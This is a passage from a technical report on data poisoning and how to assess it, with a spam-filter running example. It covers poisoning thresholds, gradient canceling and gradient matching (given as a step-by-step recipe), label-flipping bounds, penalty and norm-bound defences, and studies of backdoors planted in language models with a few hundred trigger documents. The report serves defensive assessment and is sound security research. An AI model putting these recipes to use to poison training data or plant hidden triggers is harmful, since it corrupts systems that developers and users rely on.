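| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.7 / 16.4 / 18.3 | 5.5 / 6.3 / 17.2 | 6.0 / 7.6 / 9.8 |
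| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 13.2 / 16.1 / 20.2 | 4.4 / 6.5 / 14.3 | 5.5 / 7.7 / 10.9 |

Gradient Canceling did the most damage in every case, although TGDA came close on CIFAR-10 when there was as much poison as clean data. The three-layer MNIST network lost the least accuracy, 12 points at ε = 1. When Lu and colleagues raised ε to the target's computed τ, retraining lowered accuracy nearly as much as overwriting the weights had. For logistic regression, accuracy fell 69.7 points with retraining and 70.9 with overwriting.

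These figures change a lot once the poison has to look like real data. Lu and colleagues also clipped the poisoned images to the range of values found in the clean training set. At ε = 0.03, the loss for logistic regression fell from 22.8 points to 11.3. (The 22.8 comes from their table on defences. Their main table has 23.0 for the same attack.)

| MNIST model | Clipped attack, ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
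|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 11.3 | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| Three-layer network | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Convolutional network | 5.9 | 12.5 | 13.3 |

Clipping removes about 40% to 60% of the damage, but the clipped poison is harder to filter out. Sever, a defence that removes examples with unusual gradients, recovered 10.0 points from the unclipped attack on logistic regression at ε = 0.03 but only 1.6 from the clipped one. An assessor should therefore run the attack with the limits that the real system enforces and apply them in every pass of the loop, because clipping the poison only at the end upsets a balance that the search has already found.

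### Adding poison points one at a time

For linear classifiers, two other attacks aim at a chosen target. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed the KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum. It relies on the fact that if n poison points produce a classifier in a two-class problem, then at most n points at two distinct positions, one per class, can produce the same classifier. The attacker therefore has to find only two positions and decide how many copies to place at each. Gradient Canceling refines this attack and extends it to any loss and to many more models.

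*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) instead adds poison points one at a time. The attack trains a model on the clean data and the poison found so far, finds the point whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target model, then adds the point and retrains. Each new point pushes the trained model towards the target. The attacker does not have to fix the number of points beforehand, whereas the KKT attack must be rerun for each budget.

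Suya and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to any target that training on some permitted data could produce. They measure the distance from the trained model to the target as the largest amount by which any point's loss under the trained model exceeds its loss under the target. After T poison points,

distance ≤ (R + L(target) − L(clean model))/(γ·T)

where L is the total loss on the clean data and γ is a constant for the given target and task. R is the regret, a quantity from the theory of online learning: the extra loss that a learner incurs by meeting examples one at a time, compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. The proof requires a convex loss and suitable regularisation, and under these conditions R grows no faster than log T. The distance therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. Targets with a low loss on the clean data are easier to approach.

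The theorem guarantees that the attack eventually succeeds, but it sets no upper limit on T, so success may come only after the poisoned points outnumber the clean ones. The theorem is therefore consistent with the thresholds computed earlier.

Suya and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the number of poison points. Without regularisation, the argument is short. Training can end at the target only if no other model θ has a smaller total loss on the mixed data. On the clean data, θ may be ahead of the target by L(target) − L(θ). Each poison point can make up at most M, the largest amount by which any permitted point's loss under θ exceeds its loss under the target. So

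number of poison points ≥ (L(target) − L(θ))/M

Every choice of θ gives a valid lower limit on the number of points the attacker needs, and the assessor keeps the highest. In the mean-estimation example with measurements between −10 and 10, comparing the target w = 1 with the clean estimate of 0 gives a limit of 53 points. Comparing it with estimates just below 1 raises the limit to 112, which matches the result from balancing the gradients. Suya and colleagues therefore compare the target with every model their attack passes through on the way to it.

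One test of the method used the Adult data set, which contains census records labelled by income, with 15,682 training examples. The aim was to make a support vector machine misclassify every member of a chosen group. For one group, the attack used 1,866 poison points and reduced accuracy on that group to 0.5%. No attack could have produced the same model with fewer than 1,667 points. The gap was wider for a support vector machine that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, where the attack used 5,458 points to reduce accuracy to about 90% and the lower limit was 3,850.

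With equal numbers of poison points, the attack's strength relative to the KKT attack depended on the loss. The table gives accuracy after poisoning, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Model and data | Poison points | KKT attack | Suya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits 1 and 7 | 6,192 | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Logistic regression, digits 1 and 7 | 3,907 | 97.1% | 87.1% |
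| Support vector machine, dogs and fish | 169 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 181 | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The KKT attack barely worked on logistic regression, which Suya and colleagues attribute to the search problem becoming highly non-convex under logistic loss. A company that ran only this attack on a logistic spam filter could wrongly conclude that the filter was safe. The lower limit is also hard to compute for logistic loss, because finding M is again a non-convex problem and an approximate M does not give a valid limit. Suya and colleagues therefore report limits only for support vector machines.

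### Attacks that need no target model

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) presented a stronger attack on networks in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. A metagradient is a gradient taken through the entire training run. The attack uses it to calculate how each pixel of each poisoned image affects the trained model's validation loss. The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues already used this idea. However, an exact calculation needs every intermediate state of training, which is too much to store for a large network. Engstrom and colleagues store a few states and rerun parts of the training to recover the rest, so memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

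They also had to change the training, because metagradients of ordinary runs were often infinite or useless. They replaced max pooling with average pooling, moved the normalisation layers, and scaled down the network's output, which made the final model respond more smoothly to changes in the data. The attack then repeatedly shifted each pixel a little in the direction that raises the validation loss and clipped it to the valid range.

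On CIFAR-10, the attacker could replace 1,000 of 40,000 training images (ε ≈ 0.026). Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. Engstrom and colleagues retrained with new random weights and a new random data order at every step, so the damage does not depend on one particular initialisation or order. The same poison lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% in ordinary training without the smoothing changes.

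Under the same budget and with valid pixel values, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point. Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 at a similar poisoning ratio, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to the limit on pixel values. That limit probably explains most of the gap, but the two tests also used different networks and training procedures, and clipping on MNIST removed only about half of the damage. The metagradient attacker could also change the labels, even dividing one label among several classes, while Lu and colleagues' attacker kept them fixed. A trainer can restrict such changes by accepting only labels that name a single class.

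This result makes a failed attack weaker evidence that a network is safe. An assessor who had run only Gradient Canceling with valid pixels would have passed a network that can lose 14 points to the same amount of poison. The result does not affect the thresholds, because they are proved for particular target models. The stronger test takes a lot of compute, since each update to the poison requires more than one training run, but it is practical for small networks.

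In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report damage with even less poison. They exploit a weakness of networks of rectified linear units, which output zero and pass back no gradient when their input is negative. They put a local copy of the network into a state where many units were close to switching off, then synthesised images whose gradients matched those of real images in that state. Adding 200 of these images, all with the same label, to the 60,000 MNIST images left most runs at 86–88% accuracy after five passes over the data, compared with 96% for clean training.

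This is much weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 result. Li and colleagues used one small network and one random seed, and stopped after five passes over the training data. By then, some poisoned runs had recovered to nearly the accuracy of clean training, including those with 2,000 poisoned images spread over all ten labels, so the poison may only delay learning. An assessor can check this by retraining until accuracy stops improving and recording accuracy throughout.

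### Classifiers built on a pretrained network

Many developers take a network that somebody else has pretrained, freeze it, and train only a linear classifier on its features. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, attacked this setup, assuming that the frozen network was trustworthy. With 3% poison and no limit on pixel values, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 29.5 points when the classifier was trained on the same data set as the network, and by 39.4 points when it was trained on a different one.

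The poisoned images no longer resembled anything and had far larger pixel values than real ones, so a simple filter would catch them. When the researchers penalised differences from the original images, the losses fell to 2.5 and 4.4 points. They concluded that much of the difficulty lay in the search, so they divided it into stages. Their attack first chooses a bad linear classifier, then finds harmful features for it, then looks for natural-looking images that produce those features. It did better than Gradient Canceling under the same kind of constraint.

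The formula for τ applies to such a system if the assessor treats the frozen network's features as the data. It gives a valid minimum, but the real requirement may be higher because the attacker submits images, and there may be no image that produces the features the formula assumes.

### Reading a failed attack

An attack can fail because the target is out of reach or because the search was poor, and the length of the residual helps to tell these apart. If ε is below a proven τ, the residual cannot reach zero, whatever the step size or computing time. In MNIST experiments, Lu and colleagues found that the residual levelled off above zero, and that it stayed larger when τ was further above ε. They found this both when they fixed the poisoning ratio and varied the target and when they fixed the target and varied the ratio.

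If the residual levels off even though ε is above τ, the explanation depends on the model. For a two-class linear model whose attacker may choose any features, a solution exists and the search has failed to find it. The assessor can try other step sizes, more passes and other starting points, and can let the labels vary. A failure in high dimensions is especially suspect because the search converges less easily there. With several classes or a neural network, τ is only a minimum, so the target may be unreachable even when ε exceeds it.

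Limits on the poison points can also keep the residual above zero. In the mean-estimation example with measurements up to 10, the residual stopped at 0.73, although least squares has a threshold of zero when the attacker can submit any point. The assessor can check for this by rerunning the attack without the limits. If the residual then falls to zero, the limits are protecting the model, and the assessor should confirm that the real system enforces them.

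Sometimes the residual reaches zero but the retrained model is still accurate. For a network, this usually means training ended at parameters other than the target, and retraining with several seeds will show how often that happens. If the loss is convex with a single minimum, the likely cause is that training stopped too early or the code has an error.

Accuracy can fall even when the residual stays above zero, so the assessor should still retrain after a failed search and judge the damage by the retrained model's accuracy. TGDA and metagradient attacks have no target, so they have no residual to inspect. If one of them does little harm, the assessor can compare it only with other attacks or with a proven limit.

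## When the attack aims at a single test example

A spammer who wants to deliver one advertisement only needs the filter to let that email through. This usually takes far less poisoned data than lowering the filter's overall accuracy, because many possible models misclassify any given email, and some of them are very close to the model trained on clean data.

A linear filter without a bias passes an email with features x when the score ⟨w,x⟩ is negative, so half of all parameter vectors w would let the spammer's email through. The distance from the clean model to the nearest of them is |score|/‖x‖, using the clean model's score. The clean gradient is zero at the clean model and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it, so the attacker has little gradient to cancel when the target is nearby.

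In the earlier example of estimating a mean, 1,000 clean measurements averaged 0 and the trainer rejected anything above 10. Suppose the trainer now flags every measurement that exceeds the estimate. An attacker needs 11 poison points to stop the trainer flagging a measurement of 0.1, but 112 for a measurement of 1.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that when the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a well-defined minimum, a small share of poison moves the parameters in proportion to that share, but generally raises the average clean loss only in proportion to the square of that share. Cutting the poison to a tenth therefore cuts the shift in one email's score to about a tenth and the increase in average clean loss to about a hundredth.

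Test examples also differ in how much clean data a learner needs to classify them correctly. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a test example right, then about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N are enough to defeat any defence. At that level, a random draw of n training examples would usually contain some poison. If even the most efficient filter needs 100 clean emails to learn to recognise a rare type of fraud, an attacker would need on the order of 10 poisoned emails in a training set of 1,000. They proved this for a few simplified problems, with an attacker who can both insert and remove examples. The conjecture leaves out a constant factor, so it can't certify a particular poisoning budget.

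### Gradient matching

The easiest way to make a network misclassify one image is to add that image to the training set with the wrong label, but a human checker might notice. Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that they push training in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled image would.

Suppose the attacker wants the network to call a particular otter a dog. Let a be the gradient of the loss on the otter picture labelled "dog", and let b be the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images, both taken at a clean network. The attacker minimises

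1 − ⟨a,b⟩/(‖a‖·‖b‖)

which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Only the direction counts, because gradient lengths vary too much during training to match throughout. The attack runs as follows:

1. Take a trained clean network and compute a.
2. Choose some genuine dog pictures and add small random changes to their pixels.
3. Shift, crop and flip the pictures at random, as the trainer probably will, and compute b.
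4. Adjust the pixels to reduce the mismatch, and clip the changes to the permitted size.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 passes, restart from eight different random changes, and keep the best result.

Unlike Gradient Canceling, the attack doesn't specify where training should end. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the whole training gradient keeps pointing at least partly along a, and the steps are small enough, every step lowers the loss on the otter labelled "dog". Training then approaches a stationary point of that loss. The assumption is strong, because the attacker matches gradients at one network and the trainer passes through many others. In their experiments, the alignment during training was positive on average with the poison and negative without it.

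With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and pixels changed by up to 16 intensity steps, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials on a ResNet-18. MetaPoison, an earlier attack that differentiates through a few training steps, succeeded in 42.5%. In a related test, success fell to 32.5% when the attacker skipped step 3 and so did not allow for the trainer shifting and cropping images. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, poisoning 0.05% of the data gave 80% success, and computing the poison took less than four GPU hours.

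The attacker also benefits from knowing the architecture. In a benchmark with a limit of 8 steps, poison made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against the same architecture but only 8% against VGG11. Making the poison on a mixture of architectures raised success against VGG11 to 35%. Outlier filters did little better than guessing. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise, brought success below 15% only when it also lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

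### Which examples are easiest to attack

These success rates are averages over randomly chosen targets, ten in most of the experiments, and such averages can hide large differences between attacks. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tested gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, trying all nine wrong labels for each and retraining eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

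They then looked for ways to predict the difficulty without running an attack, and tested three:

- **Steadiness.** Train 100 clean networks from different random weights for 40 passes over the data, and record after each pass whether the network gets the example right. The score, which the study calls ergodic prediction accuracy, is the fraction of correct answers. If nobody knows the true label, the share of the most common answer can stand in for it.
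- **Poisoning distance, δ.** Compute the gradient of the loss on the example with the attacker's label, and find by binary search the smallest single step against that gradient that makes the clean network give that label.
- **Budget bound, τ.** Put the model found by that step into the threshold formula for several classes.

Measuring steadiness requires many training runs. Computing δ requires only a trained model, and computing τ also requires the clean data. For one image and all nine wrong labels, computing δ took 1.3 seconds and computing τ took about 30. Despite its name, δ is a step size, so the distance the parameters move is δ times the length of the gradient.

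Like any threshold, τ applies to a single target model, so it can rank examples but cannot prove one safe. Its average values ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0034 across the study's groups. Lu and colleagues' MNIST target models, chosen to sharply reduce overall accuracy, had thresholds of roughly 0.25 to 0.6 with the ten-class constant. The data and networks differ, but the gap fits the argument that a target model that gets one chosen example wrong can be much closer to the clean model than one with poor overall accuracy.

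To test steadiness, the researchers took the 50 steadiest and 50 least steady images in each class and ran 72,000 attack trials. The table gives success rates from this and smaller tests. The last two rows are for a linear classifier trained on a frozen network and attacked with images whose features resemble the target's.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Steadiest images | Least steady images |
|---|---|---|
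| Planes, gradient matching, 1% poison | 47.3% | 93.8% |
| Dogs, gradient matching, 0.1% poison | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| Frozen network, bullseye polytope attack | 49.8% | 94.7% |
| Frozen network, feature collision attack | 1.2% | 28.4% |

Part of the gap for networks trained from scratch may be artificial, because clean networks already misclassify some of the least steady images. The clean model gave the wrong label in 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and wrong label. The frozen-network tests are more convincing because they used only images that every clean run classified correctly by the end.

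In another test, attacks on the ten steadiest images succeeded in 72.5% of trials with 5% poison, while attacks on the ten least steady succeeded in 70% with 0.1% poison, a fiftieth of the amount.

A test example's steadiness during training is a better guide to its vulnerability than the model's final confidence. In attacks meant to make a model classify planes as birds, 90.5% succeeded on a group of planes with an average final confidence of 99.99% that had been less steady during training. On a steadier group with slightly lower confidence, 46.8% succeeded.

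Steadiness separates the extremes better than it ranks the examples in between. Over 200 randomly chosen images from one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. It also failed on TinyImageNet, where in one test the attack succeeded more often on the steadiest images (66%) than on the least steady (25%). The researchers attribute this to underfitting, since each class had only 500 training images. The other two predictors, δ and τ, add information about the wrong label. When the researchers compared the easiest and hardest wrong labels for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each predictor correctly identified the easier label for eight classes.

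The study recommends that anyone measuring an attack's strength report its success on the examples that are hardest to attack, and that defenders protect the easiest. The easiest examples matter more to the spam company. It should test attacks on the emails whose misclassification would do serious harm and on those its filter learns least steadily, then report the results by group. If the filter is a logistic model with a single minimum, training reaches the same weights from any starting point, so |score|/‖x‖ is a more useful first ranking.

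### Counting the labels that must change

An attacker who can't alter the text of the trusted emails may still be able to corrupt their labels, for example by working for the firm that supplies the labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) define robustness, r, as the smallest number of labels that must change for some linear classifier to fit all the training labels and give a chosen test point the label the attacker wants.

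Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the data. The proof converts a well-known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. The goal in vertex cover is to find the fewest points in a network that together touch every link. They make one training example for each point and one for each link, and choose the features so that flipping the test point requires changing a label for at least one end of every link. The smallest number of label changes then equals the size of the smallest cover.

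Because the exact answer is out of reach for large data sets, they bracket it:

- **Lower bound.** Split the training set into small parts, solve each exactly with an integer-programming solver, and add the results. A classifier that disagrees with r labels overall must disagree with at least the minimum number in each part, so the sum cannot exceed r.
- **Upper bound.** Add many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count the original training labels it gets wrong. Changing those labels is enough for a perfect fit.

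In one case, changing two training labels was enough to allow a linear classifier that classifies a handwritten 0 as a 4. The average bounds over 15 data sets were often far apart, as these examples show. The last column shows how often the test point received the attacker's label after retraining with the label changes from the upper bound.

| Data | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Success after retraining |
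|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |
| Tweets (BERT features) | 18,000 | 0.32 | 3,795 | 99% |

Neither bound guarantees the outcome of a real training run. Even when a suitable classifier exists, training may produce a different one, which explains the 17% for digits. Also, r includes any labels that must change to make a perfect fit possible, so an attack may need fewer changes if training tolerates errors. On a set of film-review sentences, an older method that uses knowledge of the victim's model changed 67 labels on average and succeeded 61% of the time, while the average upper bound was 1,758. A high r is therefore encouraging for the company, but it is not a certificate of robustness.

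### Backdoors that need a near-constant number of documents

The thresholds so far have been ratios, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that one type of attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, however much clean data there is. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter and the rest on half or double that. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, and with 100 they did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

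This is consistent with the threshold formula, because clean data produces little gradient against a backdoor. Suppose the spam filter has a feature for a nonsense word that appears in none of the trusted emails. Changing that word's weight affects no trusted email's score, so the clean gradient remains zero and τ is zero, whether there are 1,000 trusted emails or a million. Parameters in a language model affect many texts at once, so a backdoor is less completely separated from clean data, but ordinary documents still provide little training signal about what should follow a rare trigger.

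Souly and colleagues also used a fixed recipe for the poisoned documents rather than optimising them with gradients, so an optimised attack might succeed with fewer than 250. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text to learn the behaviour, which would explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

When the attacker aims to degrade a language model generally, the share of poisoned data does matter. Halder and colleagues trained models on randomly corrupted text and found that perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose approximately as a power of that share. The exponent differed from the 2 that their theorem gives for smooth losses, and it changed with model size and training time.

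The figure of 250 does not apply to every backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the work by Souly and colleagues, describes the result as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test of whether the number needed stays constant as clean data increases.

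A more complex behaviour may need far more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), with 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on only 0.8% of prompts after further training, even with 32 attempts at each. Raising the poison to 0.1% of the corpus increased this to 20%. These results show that 250 documents are not always enough, but each figure comes from a single run, so they do not establish how the number needed grows with complexity.

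## How a penalty or a norm bound limits the models an attacker can reach

An L2 penalty pulls the parameters towards zero, so an attacker who wants a parameter vector with a large norm has to outweigh the penalty as well as the clean data. Under the logistic loss, sometimes no amount of poisoned data is enough. This protection is limited, because a classifier whose parameter vector has a much smaller norm can make the same mistakes.

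### The threshold with a penalty

Lu and colleagues derived their logistic threshold for training without a penalty. Their condition extends easily to training with one, but the formula below was derived for this report.

Training now minimises the average loss over all the data plus (β/2)‖w‖², and the gradient of the added term is βw. The full training set is 1 + ε times as large as the clean set, so when everything is measured per clean example, the balance becomes

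g + ε·p + (1 + ε)·β·w = 0

Now take the inner product with w. No example can contribute more than 0.278 towards lengthening w, so ⟨w,p⟩ is at least −0.278 and

ε·(0.278 − β‖w‖²) ≥ ⟨w,g⟩ + β‖w‖²

On the right side, the penalty adds to the pull that the poison has to overcome. On the left, it reduces what each poison point achieves, because adding an example to an average loss also adds to the penalty's total weight. The new threshold is the right side divided by the bracket if the right side is positive, and still zero otherwise.

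The condition is also sufficient if the model has no bias and the attacker can choose any features, because the attacker can then place all the poison along the vector that still has to be cancelled. The penalised loss has a single minimum, so training that converges will end at the target.

Without a penalty, the threshold was 0.94 for the spam filter that assigns 88% probability to each of its decisions and is right 75% of the time. If we ignore the filter's bias, a penalty β‖w‖² of 0.1 raises the threshold to (0.26 + 0.1)/(0.278 − 0.1), or about 2.0, so the attacker needs about 2,000 emails instead of 940.

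### A limit on length that holds for any data

If β‖w‖² is above 0.278, the bracket is negative and the condition fails at every ε. Even a training set made up entirely of poison could not produce the model. Every model that training can end at therefore satisfies

‖w‖ ≤ √(0.278/β)

This norm cap is 2.36 at β = 0.05 and 16.7 at β = 0.001. If the trainer does not penalise the bias, the same cap applies to the remaining parameters, because the average gradient with respect to the bias is zero wherever training converges.

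The cap agrees with an older result about teaching. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, asked how many examples a teacher needs to make a learner end at a chosen model when the teacher knows the algorithm and writes the whole training set. Such a teacher is in the position of a poisoner who faces no clean data. Liu and Zhu add the penalty to the summed loss, so let B be the penalty weight on that sum, which is β times the number of examples. A model without a bias then requires

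- B‖w‖²/0.2785 examples for logistic regression, rounded up;
- B‖w‖² examples for a support vector machine, rounded up;
- one example for least squares.

With B = 1 and a target of length 3, the minimums are 33, 9 and 1 examples. Liu and Zhu also construct training sets of exactly these sizes from identical copies of one example, so the minimums are attainable.

Suya and colleagues give a lower limit on the number of poison points by comparing the target with another model θ. To include the penalty, they add the target's extra penalty relative to θ to the numerator and subtract it from the denominator. If θ is a very slightly shortened copy of the target, their limit becomes the threshold formula above.

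A trained support vector machine cannot have a higher penalised loss than the model with all parameters at zero, whose hinge loss is 1, so β‖w‖² is at most 2. Balancing the gradients lowers this limit to 1. For logistic regression, comparison with the zero model gives a limit of 1.39, five times the 0.278 obtained by balancing the gradients.

The cap also applies during training if the steps are very small. No example can lengthen w faster than a fixed rate, and at the cap the penalty shortens w just as fast. A model that starts inside the cap therefore stays inside, even if an attacker changes the poison at every step. But real steps have a finite length, so one badly misclassified example with very large features can move the parameters far outside the cap in a single step. The penalty then brings them back only gradually.

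### The three-point example

The earlier example had positive points at −1 and 1 and a negative point at 0, and the target was (0, 2 ln 2), a slope of zero and a bias of 1.386. The squared length of the target is 1.92. With a penalty of β = 0.05 on both the slope and the bias, the threshold is

(0.185 + 0.096)/(0.278 − 0.096) ≈ 1.54

Without the penalty, the figure was 0.66. The attacker could reach the target with two extra positive points without the penalty, but needs five with it. The exact figure with the penalty is slightly higher, at 1.55, because the bias acts on a feature that always equals 1, which the attacker cannot change. Retraining by hand confirms that five points are needed. Four extra positive points, placed symmetrically around zero, take the bias to 1.33, and five take it to 1.41. From β ≈ 0.145, the attacker cannot reach the target with any data.

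The penalty also distorts training when there is no attacker. Unpenalised clean training ended at (0, ln 2), which correctly gives every point a two-thirds probability of being positive. With β = 0.05, clean training ends at a bias of 0.57, which lowers that probability to 64%. The formula gives a threshold of 0.09 for the correct model. The fixed bias feature raises the exact figure to about 0.12, so someone would have to add about 12% "poison" to restore the correct model.

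### Penalties on the summed loss

The cap disappears if the trainer attaches the penalty to the summed loss, as Liu and Zhu do, and keeps its weight B fixed as data arrive. The attacker then needs

ε ≥ (⟨w,g⟩ + (B/n)·‖w‖²)/0.278

where n is the number of clean examples. There is no longer a bracket that can turn negative, so every target has a finite threshold. In the three-point example, B = 0.15 has the same effect on clean training as β = 0.05, but the target's threshold is 1.01 instead of 1.54, and it stays finite however large B is.

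Adding clean data also weakens such a penalty. If the company's trusted set grows from 1,000 emails to 100,000 while B stays the same, the penalty per email falls to a hundredth of its earlier value. An assessor therefore needs to know how the training code scales its penalty before calculating a threshold.

### Weight decay in a neural network

Trainers of neural networks usually apply an L2 penalty as weight decay, which subtracts a small multiple of the weights at each step. The cap on the length of the weights also applies to a last layer without a bias. For ten classes, the gradient's lengthening effect on that layer is at most 1.10, so wherever training settles, the squared length of the layer's weights is at most 1.10/β, where β is the weight decay coefficient. A typical coefficient of 0.0005 gives a maximum length of about 47.

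That limit is loose. A ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,120 weights in its last layer. A length of 47 would allow them an average size of about 0.66, whereas a common default initialises them at sizes below 0.05. The limit is therefore unlikely to exclude a model an attacker wants. It does little in the earlier layers either. Where a network normalises a layer's output, shrinking that layer's weights leaves the output essentially unchanged, so their length has little bearing on what the network does.

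### Hard norm bounds

A hard norm bound ρ prevents an attacker from reaching any model with norm greater than ρ, whatever the data and however large a single step is. The bound doesn't change the conditions for reaching a model with norm strictly below ρ. The gradient must still be zero there, and the unpenalised threshold applies.

On the surface of the ball, training can also rest where the gradient does not vanish. A step carries the parameters straight outwards, and the projection returns them to the same place. The condition for this is

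g + ε·p = −μ·w, for some μ ≥ 0

This is the penalised balance with μ in place of (1 + ε)·β. The trainer chooses β in advance, but the data determine μ. Since μ can be zero, any model inside or on the ball that an attacker could reach without the bound remains reachable with it. Unlike a penalty, which raises every positive threshold, a hard bound never raises the threshold of a model it permits.

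The norm bound can even lower a threshold when the poison points are restricted. Suppose a filter has no bias term and classifies emails by two words. Label times features is (1, 0) for 990 of the trusted emails and (0, 1) for the other 10. The attacker can send only these two kinds of email, with either label. The target is w = (0.99995, −0.01), which has length 1 and misclassifies the 10 rare emails.

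At this target, the 990 common emails push the first weight upwards. Without a bound, the attacker has to cancel that push with about 364 mislabelled common emails and balance the second weight with about 10 mislabelled rare ones. With ρ = 1, the projection cancels the outward push, and about 16 mislabelled rare emails are enough.

The bound lets the attacker reach this particular model with fewer poisoned emails, but it does not reduce the number needed to cause the mistake. Without a bound, the attacker can leave the first weight unchanged and send 11 mislabelled rare emails. These outnumber the 10 correct ones, so the second weight becomes negative. The same 11 emails work under a hard bound and under an L2 penalty of any strength, since neither depends on a weight's sign.

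### Shorter copies of harmful models

The main objection to both defences, as the last example suggests, is that scaling down a linear classifier without a bias changes none of its decisions. Every ball around zero, however small, therefore contains a scaled-down copy of every harmful classifier of this kind, and shrinking the ball only makes the copies' predictions less confident.

A penalty has little effect on the copies. When w is short, ⟨w,g⟩ shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of w, but β‖w‖² shrinks with the square of that length and soon becomes negligible. The table uses the earlier example with one feature and no bias, where label times feature is 1 for every clean example. All three targets misclassify all of the clean data, and the attacker may use any feature value.

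| Target w | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.63 | 3.42 | 11.9 | Unreachable |
| −0.1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| −0.01 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A penalty strong enough to make the first target unreachable barely changes the threshold for the third. With 30 poison emails among 1,000, the attacker can reach the third target in every column.

Liu and Zhu likewise show that the number of examples needed to teach exact parameters grows with the penalty, but that a single example is enough to teach a decision boundary through the origin, whatever the penalty. When clean data is also present, the single poison point described earlier (at −2,000, against 1,000 clean examples at 1) still reverses every decision, and a penalty of β = 1 changes the resulting weight by about 0.1%.

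Shrinking the last layer of a neural network, including any bias, has the same effect, since it scales all the class scores equally. Halving the target's parameters also made Lu and colleagues' attacks on MNIST more damaging.

The penalty leaves the attacker with less confident models, and a trainer can look for those. When the parameters of a two-class model are close to zero, its average loss on trusted data is near 0.693. The company can exclude the short copies that the penalty still allows by refusing to deploy any filter with a loss close to that figure. This check works only against attacks on overall accuracy. In the two-word example, the harmful filter still classifies 99% of the trusted emails correctly, so its average loss would not look unusual.

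### The length of the features

A limit on the length of the features restrains the attacker where a limit on the parameters does not. Suppose the trainer rejects every example whose feature vector is longer than R. When w is close to zero, the model is undecided about every example, and the gradient on an example is −½ times its label times its features. The clean gradient is then −½·E[yx], where E[yx] is the average of label times features over the clean data. No poison point has a gradient longer than R/2, so to bring the total to zero the attacker needs

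ε ≥ ‖E[yx]‖/R

In the one-feature example, E[yx] is 1, so the formula gives 0.1 for R = 10 and 1 for R = 1. These values are consistent with the thresholds computed earlier for short targets.

The protection depends on the length of E[yx] relative to R, the length of the longest permitted example. Words that are equally common in spam and legitimate mail cancel in the average, so E[yx] can be much shorter than a typical email's feature vector. If its length is a tenth of R, the necessary ratio is 0.1, even though the trainer admits no emails with unusually long feature vectors.

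A bias adds a requirement. Its feature always equals 1, so the matching entry of E[yx] is the difference between the shares of the two classes. If 80% of the trusted emails are legitimate, the attacker needs a ratio of at least 0.6 to bring the whole model, including the bias, close to zero. This requirement disappears when the classes are balanced.

The bounds on parameters and features also act together. No score can exceed ρR, and an example contributes most towards lengthening w at a margin of 1.278. If ρR is below 1.278, the attacker can't reach that margin, and the ceiling falls from 0.278 to

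ρR/(1 + e^(ρR))

At ρR = 0.1, for instance, the ceiling is 0.048. A tighter ρ does not necessarily help, however, because the clean data's pull also falls.

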